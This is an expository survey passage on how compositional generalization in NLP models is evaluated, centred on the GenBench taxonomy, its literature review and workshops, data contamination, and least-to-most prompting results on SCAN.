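To measure agreement between two splits, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models. Let C be the number of pairs that both splits put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, for n models,

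τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Six models make 15 pairs, so if two splits rank 10 pairs in the same order and 5 in the opposite order, τ is 0.33. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The average over all pairs of different splits was only 0.22, which corresponds to agreement on about 61% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this disagreement was noise, since repeating a test with different random seeds gave an average of 0.76 rather than 1. But only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. BART, for example, scored 78.6% on the new combinations in COGS, 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split, and 67.6% on "jump" in the reversed version of SCAN.

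The researchers then looked for what made two splits agree.

| Pairs of splits | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, different way of splitting | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same way of splitting | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |
| Both datasets written by people | 0.54 |
| Both datasets artificial | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |

Each way of splitting a dataset reflects a particular idea of what compositional generalization is, such as handling longer inputs. Two splits ranked networks slightly more similarly when they shared a dataset (0.38) than when they shared such an idea (0.32). The difference is small, but results on the length splits support it. The rankings on longer SCAN commands and longer GeoQuery questions had a τ of −0.09, so a network's advantage over another on SCAN gives almost no reason to expect the same order on GeoQuery.

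The high agreement between the datasets written by people is harder to interpret. There were only two, and they may have agreed partly because both involved turning questions into database queries, or because the researchers split them in the same four ways. Some of the strongest agreement was also between a random split and a compositional one. For example, the random split of GeoQuery ranked the models in nearly the same order as a split of Spider that withheld combinations (τ = 0.84), so both rankings may have depended mostly on how good the models were at writing database queries in general.

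Pretraining created another problem. The COGS training set never has "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, but the pretraining data for T5 and BART may include many sentences in which someone saw a hedgehog. Sun and colleagues replaced such words with meaningless strings that the models could not have learned about during pretraining. The table gives accuracy on the new combinations in COGS.

| Model | Original words | Pronounceable strings | Random letters |
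|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| BART | 78.6% | 44.5% | 33.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 56.1% | 57.6% | 56.6% |

The pretrained models fell behind the ordinary transformer. Both still scored 99.7% or more on ordinary COGS test sentences containing the strings, so the strangeness of the strings alone does not explain the drop. Much of the models' original advantage on COGS thus came from already knowing the words. To be sure that a combination is new to a pretrained model, researchers need to know what was in the pretraining text as well as how the fine-tuning data was split.

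## The five axes of the GenBench taxonomy, 2022 to 2023

The disagreement between compositional tests was part of a larger problem. By 2022, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language, used the word "generalization" for many things. One study might test a translation system on unusually long sentences, another might apply a classifier of product reviews to a new kind of product, and another might train a model in English and test it in Japanese. Each could report that its model generalized well or badly, but the results would describe different abilities.

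Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) proposed a common way to describe such experiments in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Verna Dankers was among the 20 authors. The taxonomy was the first result of GenBench, a project led by Dieuwke Hupkes, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in October 2023. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the field had no common standards for evaluating generalization, so developers usually did not test new models for it systematically.

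Most researchers still relied on random splits, where scores had risen very fast. On GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, they went from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other studies kept finding that models with excellent scores on random splits failed elsewhere. Hupkes and colleagues wanted to make it possible to see how these studies related to each other. They reviewed several hundred papers and described each experiment along five axes:

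- **Motivation:** why the researchers ran the test.
- **Generalization type:** what kind of generalization they wanted to test.
- **Shift type:** how the test data differ statistically from the data the model learned from.
- **Shift source:** how that difference came about.
- **Shift locus:** which stages of training and testing it lies between.

### Motivations and types

The motivation axis has four values, and safety is not among them.

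- **Practical.** Researchers want to know where they can use a model, or how to improve it. They might test whether a language model copes with texts from a later period than its training data.
- **Cognitive.** Researchers compare a model's generalization with that of people, or use models to develop hypotheses about how people generalize.
- **Intrinsic.** Researchers want to know whether a model has learned a task in the intended way or only found a shortcut that works on familiar data.
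- **Fairness and inclusivity.** Researchers examine whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. This value also covers some studies of efficiency, because models that need less data and computing power are easier to use for small languages and for groups with few resources.

The next axis has six values. The table gives an example of each.

| Generalization type | Example |
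|---|---|
| Compositional | Carrying out "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice" |
| Structural | Giving "wugs" as the plural of the invented noun "wug" |
| Across tasks | Answering questions after training on translation and summarization |
| Across languages | Judging Japanese reviews after learning from labeled English ones |
| Across domains | Translating internet comments after training on edited text |
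| Robustness | Recognizing that two sentences contradict each other without relying on the word "not" |

The last example comes from a real problem in popular datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Negation was so common in the contradictions that models could often guess the answer without comparing the sentences. Researchers use robustness tests to look for accidental clues of this kind.

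Compositional and structural generalization are easy to confuse. A compositional test needs an input and a separate output that represents its meaning, such as a command and the actions it calls for, whereas a structural test only needs correct forms. For example, a model can produce the plural "wugs" without knowing what a wug is. Language models are awkward to test for compositional generalization because their inputs and outputs are both text. In 2022, Hupkes and colleagues knew of few systematic attempts and left open whether and how researchers could do it properly.

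### How the data differ

The shift type is the most mathematical of the axes. Let x be an input, such as a product review, and y an output, such as "positive" or "negative". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and output, and it always equals the product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) is the probability of the input. The factor p(y|x) is the probability of each output once the input is known, so it describes the task. If p is the distribution of the training data and q that of the test data, there are four possibilities:

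- **No shift:** q(x) = p(x) and q(y|x) = p(y|x). This is the traditional random split.
- **Covariate shift:** q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, a model learns to judge reviews of some products and then has to judge reviews of newly released ones. The inputs are different, but the task is the same.
- **Label shift:** q(x) = p(x) but q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). For example, a model learns whether sentences are positive or negative, and then has to say whether the same sentences are toxic.
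- **Full shift:** q(x) ≠ p(x) and q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). This can happen when researchers adapt a translation system to a new pair of languages.

Researchers rarely test a model directly under label shift, because it is unclear what a good answer would be. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. A model trained only on software reviews has no basis for changing its answer. Researchers can train it further on mascara reviews or add the type of product to every input. "Software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run" are then different inputs, each with its own correct answer, so the label shift becomes a covariate shift. If each kind of review is as common in training as in test, there may be no shift left. Prompts for language models work in much the same way, since a question such as "Is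 this sentence toxic?" specifies the task.

In the GenBench taxonomy, "label shift" means a change in p(y|x), which others call concept shift. This can mislead readers from other parts of machine learning, where the term often means a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each output, while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose that 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a fever, and that the proportion of sick people in a population rises from 1% to 10%. That is label shift in the more common sense. But the proportion of people with a fever also rises, from 10.8% to 18%, and the probability that a person with a fever is sick rises from about 8% to 50%. Since both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed, the GenBench taxonomy would count this case as a full shift.

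The axis has two more values for experiments that do not fit these definitions. "Multiple shifts", which GenBench's website calls "double shift", covers experiments with more than one shift, for example one between the pretraining and fine-tuning data and another between the fine-tuning and test data. "Assumed shift" covers studies that claim to test generalization but do not check how the test data relate to the training data.

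Researchers sometimes leave a shift unchecked because general knowledge of language makes it plausible. Sometimes they have the training data but publish no thorough analysis of it, and sometimes they can't check because the developer keeps the data secret. For example, BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, includes several tasks designed to test generalization, but the training data of the models tested were not public. The GenBench team says on its website that it hopes the label for unchecked shifts will be temporary.

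### Who controls the difference

To compare the sources of a shift, Hupkes and colleagues imagine that all the data in an experiment come from a single pool, the base distribution. Every item in the pool has a property τ (tau) that matters for the test, such as the length of a sentence. A partitioning rule f looks at τ and returns "true" or "false", and an item belongs in a set if the rule for that set returns "true". For the training data,

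p(x, y) = p_base(x, y | f_train(τ) = true),

and the test and pretraining data have their own rules. In SCAN's length split, for instance, τ is the number of actions that a command requires. The training rule returns "true" for up to 22 actions and the test rule for 24 or more.

The property can be something not visible in the text, such as the date a sentence was written or how quickly a particular model learned it. It can also depend on the other items in the pool. In CFQ, nobody can tell from a single question whether it belongs in the test set, because compound divergence depends on how often each combination occurs in both sets.

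The four sources differ in how much the experimenter can decide.

| Shift source | Data | What the experimenter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | Existing collections that already differ, such as fiction and telephone calls | Neither the data nor the partitioning rule |
| Partitioned natural data | An existing collection, split in an artificial way, such as by sentence length | The partitioning rule |
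| Generated shift | An existing collection and a set made for the experiment | The contents of the new set |
| Fully generated | Data from a grammar or templates, as in SCAN | The data and the partitioning rule |

A failure is easier to explain when researchers have more control over the data. Fiction and telephone calls differ in vocabulary, subject, grammar and sentence length, so a drop in accuracy between them could have many causes. When researchers write the grammar themselves, they can change one property and keep the rest fixed. But natural data is closer to the conditions in which people use a model.

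According to the GenBench FAQ, a text collection still counts as naturally occurring if researchers remove faulty or noisy examples. It no longer counts if the change relates to the generalization test, for example if they remove every sentence that contains a negation.

### Where in the pipeline the difference lies

The locus axis records which stages of a model's training and testing use different data. Researchers usually pretrain a modern language model on large amounts of general text. They may then train it further, or fine-tune it, on a smaller set of examples for a particular task before testing it. Not every model goes through all of these stages. The older networks in the SCAN experiments had no pretraining, and a model that only receives a prompt isn't trained further after pretraining.

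| Shift locus | Where the data differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | Between training and test, usually without pretraining | A new network learns short SCAN commands and has to carry out long ones |
| Finetune train–test | Between fine-tuning and test | A pretrained model learns from the COGS training set and has to handle its new combinations |
| Pretrain–train | Between pretraining and later training, with an ordinary random split at the end | A general translation system learns to translate medical texts |
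| Pretrain–test | Between pretraining and test | A language model receives a prompt for an unfamiliar task |
| Multiple loci | Between pretraining and training, and again between training and test | Researchers compare several pretrained models on a fine-tuning task with a shifted test set |

The locus determines which part of the process an experiment can evaluate. A pretrain–train experiment shows whether pretraining produced a useful starting point, but not how the final model handles a shift, because there is none between the final training stage and testing. In a train–test experiment, researchers may study one finished network or the procedure that produced it. Liška and colleagues tested the procedure by training 50,000 networks on lookup tables, and found that ordinary training rarely led to a compositional solution.

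A fine-tuned model can also encounter a shift that its locus label leaves out. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on COGS, which counts as finetune train–test, but that label doesn't show whether the withheld combinations were also absent from the pretraining text.

Under GenBench, researchers who test a pretrained language model on predicting text should choose train–test, despite the pretraining, because the model was already trained on that task.

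### Evaluation cards

Hupkes and colleagues also designed the evaluation card, a small grid that shows the values on all five axes, so that researchers would use the taxonomy for new work. Researchers choose a symbol for each experiment and put it next to the values that apply. A tool on the GenBench website produces the code for including the grid in a paper. The idea follows earlier proposals for standard descriptions of models and datasets.

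A card can hold more detail than the labels in the literature review. Hupkes and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an experiment in which researchers fine-tune several pretrained models in one language and test them in another. Its labels in the review would be "multiple shifts" and "multiple loci". The card shows a label shift between pretraining and fine-tuning and a covariate shift between fine-tuning and test.

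Moisio and colleagues filled in a card for their splits of European Parliament speeches. Moisio and colleagues chose these values:

- **Motivation:** primarily intrinsic, because they wanted to know whether translation models learn the systematic rules of a language, but also practical, because users need to know how well a model handles new combinations.
- **Type:** compositional.
- **Shift type:** covariate, since the sentences change and the task does not.
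- **Source:** partitioned natural data.
- **Locus:** train–test. They added that others could fine-tune a pretrained model on the same data, which would make the locus finetune train–test.

Some of the values describe a dataset, but the locus depends on how researchers use it. Two papers that use the same benchmark may therefore need different cards.

Later projects with similar names focus on other problems in reporting. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) describes existing attempts at standardization as insufficient and points to persistent shortcomings in reproducibility, accessibility and governance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a format for interpreting reports of AI evaluations. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs that project, focuses on the information behind a published score, such as the prompts, the generation settings and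 who carried out the evaluation.

### Three experiments classified

The table applies the taxonomy to two experiments from the Amsterdam line of work and a hypothetical one with a language model. Hupkes and colleagues give the source labels for PCFG SET and the English-Dutch study. The other labels follow from their definitions, and some are debatable.

| Axis | PCFG SET systematicity test | English-Dutch systematicity test, synthetic sentences | Prompted model with secret training data |
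|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Practical |
| Generalization type | Compositional | Compositional | Compositional |
| Shift type | Covariate | Covariate | Assumed |
| Shift source | Fully generated | Generated shift | Probably generated shift |
| Shift locus | Train–test | Train–test | Pretrain–test |

The PCFG SET test is the clearest of the three. The property τ is whether an input contains at least one of four pairs of adjacent operations, such as "swap repeat". No training input contains any of these pairs, and every test input contains at least one. Since "swap" and "repeat" have the same effects in both sets, this is a covariate shift. The researchers generated all the data and trained their networks from scratch.

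The motivation of *Compositionality decomposed* is less obvious. Hupkes and colleagues wanted to find out whether networks learn compositional solutions, which suggests an intrinsic motivation. But they took their tests from theories of human language, and the overgeneralization test came from research on how children learn, so an annotator could also argue for "cognitive".

In the English-Dutch study, the training data were ordinary translations and the researchers wrote templates for the synthetic test sentences, so on the source axis this is a generated shift. Dankers and colleagues report that the synthetic sentences were simpler and shorter, averaging 9 words compared with 16 in the training collection. The inputs therefore differed, but the task was still to translate them into Dutch.

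But this covariate shift differs in kind from the one in the PCFG SET test. Dankers and colleagues withheld no combinations, so the label does not mean that "the poet criticises the king" was new to their networks. The natural sentences in the idiom test came from the training collection, so there was no shift between training and test. A single set of labels for the whole study would hide these differences.

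For the last column, suppose a company wants to control a robot with a language model whose developer keeps the training data secret. Its engineers write a prompt with a few SCAN commands and the correct actions, then ask the model to carry out a new command. They do not change the model's weights, so the locus is pretrain–test. They hope the command is new to the model but can't check, so the shift is assumed. If the model learned only from natural text, the source is a generated shift. But SCAN has been public since 2017, and the training data may contain its commands with the answers, in which case there may be no relevant shift.

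The type of generalization is also debatable. The engineers ask for a new combination of familiar commands, which is compositional. But Hupkes and colleagues discuss prompting mainly as generalization across tasks, because a model trained to predict text has to perform a different task.

The locus axis also has no value for a shift between the examples in a prompt and the question that follows, because the formal scheme treats a prompted model as having an empty training set. The engineers could create such a shift by putting only short commands in the prompt and then asking for a long one, just as SCAN's length split puts short commands in the training data and long ones in the test data. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiments depended on this kind of shift between the study examples and the queries of each episode.

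### Problems with the categories

The motivations overlap because people often have several reasons for an experiment. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that a model that generalizes like a person should also do well on practical tests. They classify motivations by the reasons that researchers state, so the same compositional test is cognitive if the researchers say that machines should generalize as people do, and practical if they want to know which technique scores best. GenBench nevertheless records only one motivation per experiment, so Moisio and colleagues would have had to drop one of theirs.

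The axis is still useful because readers need to know a test's purpose to judge whether it was suitable. For example, researchers who state a practical aim but use only artificial data need some reason to think that the result applies to real text. The label is best understood as a record of what the researchers wanted to learn, not as a property of the test.

The generalization types are a more serious problem, since they do not all describe the same kind of thing. "Compositional" and "structural" refer to abilities. "Across tasks", "across languages" and "across domains" refer to what differs between two sets of data. "Robustness" refers mainly to the purpose of finding out whether a model relies on accidental patterns. A single experiment can easily fit more than one type.

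The taxonomy's types of generalization can be hard to tell apart. Hupkes and colleagues cite a study of translation from short to long sentences as an example of compositional generalization. Under robustness, they discuss a proposal to make tests harder by putting all the longer sentences in the test set. Both experiments could use the same data and the same split. Similarly, they list texts in African American English as an example of a different domain, but their discussion of robustness includes models that work poorly for underrepresented groups.

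Sun and colleagues found conflicting rankings, which suggests that two experiments may measure different things even when they clearly belong to the same type. A shared label can help a researcher find related tests, but it is not a reason to substitute one for another.

The shift types have exact definitions, but researchers can seldom apply them exactly. Nobody can write down the true distribution of English sentences, and two collections of natural text almost always differ in some way. According to GenBench, there is probably always a covariate shift between pretraining and fine-tuning, but the taxonomy records one only when the difference is relevant, because a label that applied to every study would not distinguish any of them. It also does not count the special markers that some models see in place of hidden words during pretraining but not during fine-tuning, although these are strictly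 a covariate shift too.

This is a reasonable choice for sorting papers, but it means that "covariate shift" is usually a judgment about an experiment's design rather than a measurement, and the judgment can be wrong. Researchers commonly assume that a change of domain is a covariate shift, but it can also change the correct answers, as in the mascara example. Hupkes and colleagues label such cases as covariate if the underlying task stays the same, unless the study says otherwise.

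The labels also don't indicate how large a shift is, which Hupkes and colleagues regard as a limitation. For example, the European Parliament splits with a compound divergence of 0.1 get the same labels as those with a divergence of 1.0. Moisio and colleagues also made random splits, which count as having no shift because both parts come from the same distribution. With 30,000 test sentences, these had a compound divergence of 0.52, because most pairs of words are rare and many end up in only one part by chance. A test with no shift under the taxonomy can therefore contain more new combinations than a test designed to have a shift.

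Compositional tests are also hard to classify as covariate shift, which requires p(y|x) to be the same in training and test. When researchers hold back every input with a certain combination, those inputs have zero probability in the training distribution, so p(y|x) is undefined for them there. The researchers can say that it stays the same only because they know the rule that produced the data. The network must infer that rule from the training examples, and more than one rule may fit them.

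For PCFG SET this is a small worry, because the operations have simple effects and the intended rule is natural to infer. COGS is harder to defend. Hupkes and colleagues use its test set as an example of covariate shift, but *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (2025) argues that in one of the hard COGS tasks, the training data leave the intended answer ambiguous or even contradict it. On that view, the failure is partly due to the test. The paper also argues that pretraining can resolve the ambiguity without defeating the purpose of the test. The labels "compositional" and "covariate" on a card don't show whether a learner had enough information to find the right answer.

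Some tests of composition also involve no shift between data distributions. For example, the PCFG SET overgeneralization test examined networks' answers to exceptions that were in the training data. Three of the taxonomy's five axes describe the shift, so they don't apply to such tests.

Finally, the taxonomy covers only models' behavior. Hupkes and colleagues left out studies of models' internal representations, though they thought a later version could in principle include them. Vegner and colleagues' objection to purely behavioral tests therefore also applies to the taxonomy. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) also treats generalization as, among other things, a process. A learner can form a general rule from examples, extend the rule to new situations, or adapt it to a different context by analogy. Two models could get the same score on a test through different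 processes, and the card for that test would be identical for both.

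## What the GenBench review found and how the taxonomy has been used since 2023

Hupkes and colleagues published the taxonomy with a literature review, in which they labeled published experiments on all five axes to see which kinds of generalization NLP researchers were testing and which they were neglecting. The 2022 preprint covers 619 experiments from 449 papers, and the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700. The proportions below come from the preprint.

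### How the researchers chose and labeled papers

Hupkes and colleagues started with papers they already knew, then searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP research, for titles and abstracts containing "generalization" or "generalize" in British or American spelling. They removed papers that used the word in another sense, such as presenting a generalization of a method, and papers that used only random splits. They also excluded studies that combined text with images or other media. If a paper contained several kinds of experiment, they gave each its own entry.

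One annotator chose a label for each axis and a second checked the choices. If they could not agree, they brought in a third. This catches careless mistakes, but it does not show how often two people working separately would choose the same labels, which matters because the taxonomy's categories overlap.

| Axis | Most common | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, by far | Fairness and inclusivity: 3% |
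| Generalization type | Across domains, over 30% | Structural and across languages were the rarest |
| Shift type | Covariate, the vast majority | Assumed shifts were fairly common and increasing |
| Shift source | Naturally occurring, almost half | Fully generated: 11% |
| Shift locus | Train–test and finetune train–test, together a majority | Pretrain–test and multiple loci were the rarest, but increasing |

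Hupkes and colleagues worried most about the rise in assumed shifts, which researchers suppose exist but do not check. Most experiments with assumed shifts tested a pretrained model directly, without further training. Hupkes and colleagues blamed the rise on the growing use of huge training datasets, many of them not public, and called the trend a movement "in the wrong direction".

### Practical aims and artificial data

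Some experiments did not suit their stated purpose. More than 20% of the practically motivated ones used fully generated data or split natural data artificially, and Hupkes and colleagues asked how much such tests could reveal about models in use. However, the figure combines two different cases, because an artificial split of parliamentary speeches still tests a model on sentences that people said, unlike a fully generated test such as SCAN.

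The mismatch between motivation and test data was clearest in research on compositional generalization. Researchers tested it mostly with fully generated data, yet their most common motivation was practical. They might argue, for instance, that a compositional model would learn from fewer examples. Hupkes and colleagues replied that this link between compositionality and efficient learning is familiar from human learning, but they knew of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

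Experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues support them, since scores on artificial tests did not predict results on natural language well. Neither study shows that composition is useless in practice.

Hupkes and colleagues also noticed a problem with the cognitive studies, which nearly always trained a new network from scratch. Adults in psychology experiments already have a lifetime of experience with language, almost none of which the experimenter controls, so in that respect they are more like a pretrained model.

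Hupkes and colleagues ended the review by recommending that researchers state their motivation, check that the experiment fits it, and do more work on fairness and on languages other than English. They also wanted more studies that compare different kinds of test, and more that follow generalization through every stage of training.

### What a keyword search can show

Hupkes and colleagues found papers by searching for the word "generalization". They acknowledged that this was not a good way to find fairness studies, and that researchers who work across languages often write "transfer" instead. The 3% figure for fairness is therefore a weak estimate of how much work existed. They still suspected that the low number of cross-lingual studies reflected the field's focus on English, but their sample cannot show whether a subject was neglected or was described in different terms.

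The main search, which used the Anthology, would also miss some of the most influential compositional work. Lake and Baroni presented SCAN at a machine learning conference, and *Compositionality decomposed* appeared in a general AI journal. The review's authors could still add such papers from their own reading.

The sample also cannot show how common generalization testing was in NLP as a whole, since Hupkes and colleagues removed papers with only random splits, and the counts don't measure how well models did. Comparisons within the sample are more reliable. For example, if researchers who write "generalization" test composition mainly on artificial data, a few missing papers are unlikely to reverse that pattern. The rise in assumed shifts is also plausible because more and more researchers were using models whose training data they could not inspect.

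### The workshops and the shared benchmark

The review describes past research but supplies no standard tests. Hupkes and colleagues wanted a shared platform for such tests, run by a broad community instead of a single group. GenBench (2023) set out to build one through a workshop at EMNLP, a major NLP conference, in Singapore that December. Besides ordinary papers, the organizers invited submissions to a "collaborative benchmarking task", to which participants could contribute a new dataset, a new split of an old one, or a task for a prompted model. The organizers especially wanted tests of fairness, tests covering several languages, and tests of language models whose training data the experimenter does not control. They planned to put the best submissions on a leaderboard and run them on many models.

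Submissions included the Europarl splits of Moisio and colleagues. Diera, Dahou and colleagues (2023) won the best paper award for *GenCodeSearchNet*. They used the taxonomy to design a test of how well models find computer code from an English description, and added a new set of examples in R, a programming language largely missing from earlier datasets.

Several other papers measured how far scores fall under more realistic conditions. In *90% F1 Score in Relation Triple Extraction*, Saini, Pal and colleagues (2023) examined systems that extract facts such as "Paris, capital of, France" from text. The systems had scored 90% or more on tests in which every sentence contained such a fact. When the tests also included sentences without any, scores fell by about 10–15% on one dataset and 6–14% on another. Another paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st GenBench Workshop on (Benchmarking) Generalisation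 in NLP* reports that misinformation detectors scored 7–8% lower when the test posts came from periods missing from the training data.

### Hate speech splits from a model's own representations

A much larger drop came from Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*. Experimenters usually choose a split by a property they can see, such as sentence length or date. Züfle and colleagues suspected that what is difficult for a model may not look difficult to a person, so they let the model's internal representations determine the split. Their method has four steps:

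1. Fine-tune a language model to recognize hate speech.
2. Record the list of numbers with which its last layer represents each post.
3. Group posts with similar representations into clusters.
4. Put some clusters in the test set and the rest in the training set, then train a new model on this split.

The test set contained 10% of the posts and had the same proportion of hateful posts as the training set. In the harder of two versions, the researchers began with the cluster farthest from all the others and added its nearest neighbors until the test set was full. The training set therefore contained almost no posts from that region of the model's internal space.

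They tried this with four models on about 22,000 Reddit comments, 23.5% of them hateful. They measured the F1 score for hateful comments, which combines the share of flagged comments that are hateful with the share of hateful comments that the model flags. On random splits, all four models scored about 82%. On the harder split, most scores were between 0 and 25%, while flagging every comment would score 38%. On a second dataset, of posts from Twitter and Gab, scores fell by about 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

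Models trained on the new training sets did about as well as models trained on random samples when tested on data the researchers had set aside at the start, so the new training sets were not simply bad. A split made with one model's representations was also hard for the other models, but this effect depended on fine-tuning the first model for the task. No visible property of the posts clearly explained which splits were difficult.

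Züfle and colleagues regard these splits as an approximation of the worst case. Someone deploying a hate speech filter could use them to learn that it has large blind spots, but not how often real posts fall into one. The three experiments also show why it matters that the taxonomy does not record the size of a shift. Posts from a new month and posts from a filter's blind spot may both involve a covariate shift, but the filter loses a few points on the first and almost stops working on the second.

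### The project after 2023

The second workshop took place in Miami in November 2024, and its benchmarking task dealt only with large language models. GenBench (2024) asked participants to choose one of three well-known tests and make a version that was further from a particular training collection. The tests were MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (programming problems) and SiQA (questions about social situations). The training collections were C4, RedPajama and Dolma, all of them public and searchable. Each participant had to propose a way to measure the distance and supply at least 200 examples.

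This addressed the complaint about assumed shifts by making researchers look at the training data. Few researchers took it up. According to the organizers' message in *GenBench 2024* (2024), they accepted two full papers for the benchmarking task, compared with 11 for the main part of the workshop. But the program included work on subjects the review had found neglected. *The SlayQA benchmark of social reasoning*, by Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), tests whether models can handle new gender-neutral pronouns, and two other papers present multilingual benchmarks.

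GenBench seems to have held no workshop in 2025. In January 2026, the ACL Anthology's page for the workshop listed only the 2023 and 2024 proceedings. The University of Amsterdam said in November 2023 that the leaderboard would appear soon, but in September 2025 GenBench's home page listed only the taxonomy, the review and its visualizations, the evaluation cards and the collection of papers. The latest news item was from July 2024.

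After the GenBench workshops, *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025), the association's main conference, had "Generalization of NLP Models" as its special theme. The description of its *Panel on the Generalization of NLP Models* (2025) gives the same reason for studying generalization as the first GenBench workshop, in almost the same words: models should behave robustly, reliably and fairly on data unlike their training data. Neither the theme nor the panel description shows that researchers at the conference used the taxonomy's five axes.

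A more recent paper suggests that researchers can cite the taxonomy without adopting it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, refer to the GenBench paper, but they organize their experiments by three of the older Amsterdam properties and do not classify them along the five axes in their main text. They also change what the three properties mean:

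- **Substitutivity.** In the PCFG SET test, a network had to treat two synonyms alike. Here, a model has to judge whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested.
- **Systematicity.** The PCFG SET test withheld pairs of operations from training. Here, a model has to work out which conclusions follow from a phrase. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
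- **Overgeneralization.** In PCFG SET, applying a rule to an exception was evidence that the network had learned the rule. Here it is simply a mistake, such as concluding that a turncoat is a kind of coat.

Both tests are reasonable, but the two papers' "systematicity" scores measure different abilities. GenBench was meant to prevent this kind of confusion, but its cards would help only partly. They would show that only one test withheld data, but they would label both tests "compositional".

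### Why secret training data is a problem

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard replaced SCAN, COGS and PCFG SET because those tests were designed for networks trained from scratch, where the experimenter chooses the training data. A pretrained model has probably already been trained on much of the material.

Data contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It can raise a model's score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. If a model has memorized the answers to 40% of a test and can work out half of the rest, it will score 70%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. Someone who does not know which questions leaked cannot correct the score.

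Identifying a shift type in GenBench requires comparing the test data with the training data, which outsiders cannot do if a company keeps the training data secret. They then cannot tell whether a model that handles a supposedly new combination correctly composed the answer or remembered it. If the model gets it wrong, it may have failed to combine the parts or may have seen too little of one of them in training.

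In *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, Saha and Choudhury (2025) expect it to become nearly impossible to guarantee that a test is new to a model. They propose asking models to predict what individual users will do, instead of testing knowledge or reasoning. This may be a good broad measure of generalization, but it would not show whether a model can recombine familiar words by a rule.

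Public training collections solve part of the problem. With Dolma, for example, a researcher can search for a test question and see whether it is there. But the result applies only to models trained on Dolma, and a search for exact wording can miss a paraphrase or a translation. Even with access to all the fine-tuning data in their hate speech experiments, Züfle and colleagues found no visible property that explained which test sets were hard.

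Hupkes and colleagues suggested borrowing methods from experiments with people, whose past experience researchers cannot inspect either. Psychologists often use invented words because they can be almost certain that a participant has never formed the plural of "wug". Sun, Williams and Hupkes similarly put meaningless strings into COGS, which did not require access to the pretraining text. However, this method only guards against familiarity with particular words, and the sentence patterns could still have appeared there.

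Consistency tests need even less information about training. If two questions must have the same answer and a model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the training data contained. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes had tested English-Dutch translation this way. The first GenBench workshop gave its best data award to Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) for *Cross-lingual consistency of factual knowledge in multilingual language models*, which applies the idea to facts stated in different languages.

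Inconsistency is therefore good evidence of a fault, even when a model's training data is secret. Consistency is weaker evidence of understanding, because a model may have memorized both answers or may make the same mistake twice. A consistency score also does not measure how far a question was from the training data, so it cannot confirm an assumed shift.

Hupkes and colleagues considered the possibility that a model trained on an enormous amount of English rarely encounters truly unfamiliar input in practice, and so might not need complex forms of generalization. They did not say whether they believed this, but asked researchers who do to state it openly and explain why. Without access to the training data, the claim that a model rarely encounters unfamiliar input is as hard to check as the claim that it has generalized.

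## Composition in large language models, 2022 to 2026

Large language models are trained on so much text that researchers often can't tell which combinations are new to a model. The models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which the SCAN experiments didn't allow networks to do.

*-CFQ* (2020), which enlarged the CFQ experiments, reports that larger training sets kept improving performance but that new combinations remained hard at every size.

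Written steps matter because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Each such pass is called a forward pass. A model that has to answer immediately must do all its composing inside those layers, which is usually called latent reasoning. If the model first writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer onward. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. A model that composes well with a chain of thought can still be poor at latent composition.

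### Dividing a problem into written steps

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how much written steps can help on SCAN's length split, where the best recurrent network had scored 20.8%. They did no training. One prompt contained 8 examples of how to divide a long command into shorter ones, and another contained 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the method works like this:

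1. The model lists simpler commands: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. It translates "look right".
3. The researchers' program adds that answer to the prompt and asks for "look around right", then continues until the model has translated the whole command.

The table compares this with two other kinds of prompt. The models are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the figures for text-davinci-002 are based on 100 randomly chosen commands.

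| Kind of prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | 99.7% | 76.0% | 60.7% |
| Chain of thought | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Examples only | 16.7% | 6.0% | 0.4% |

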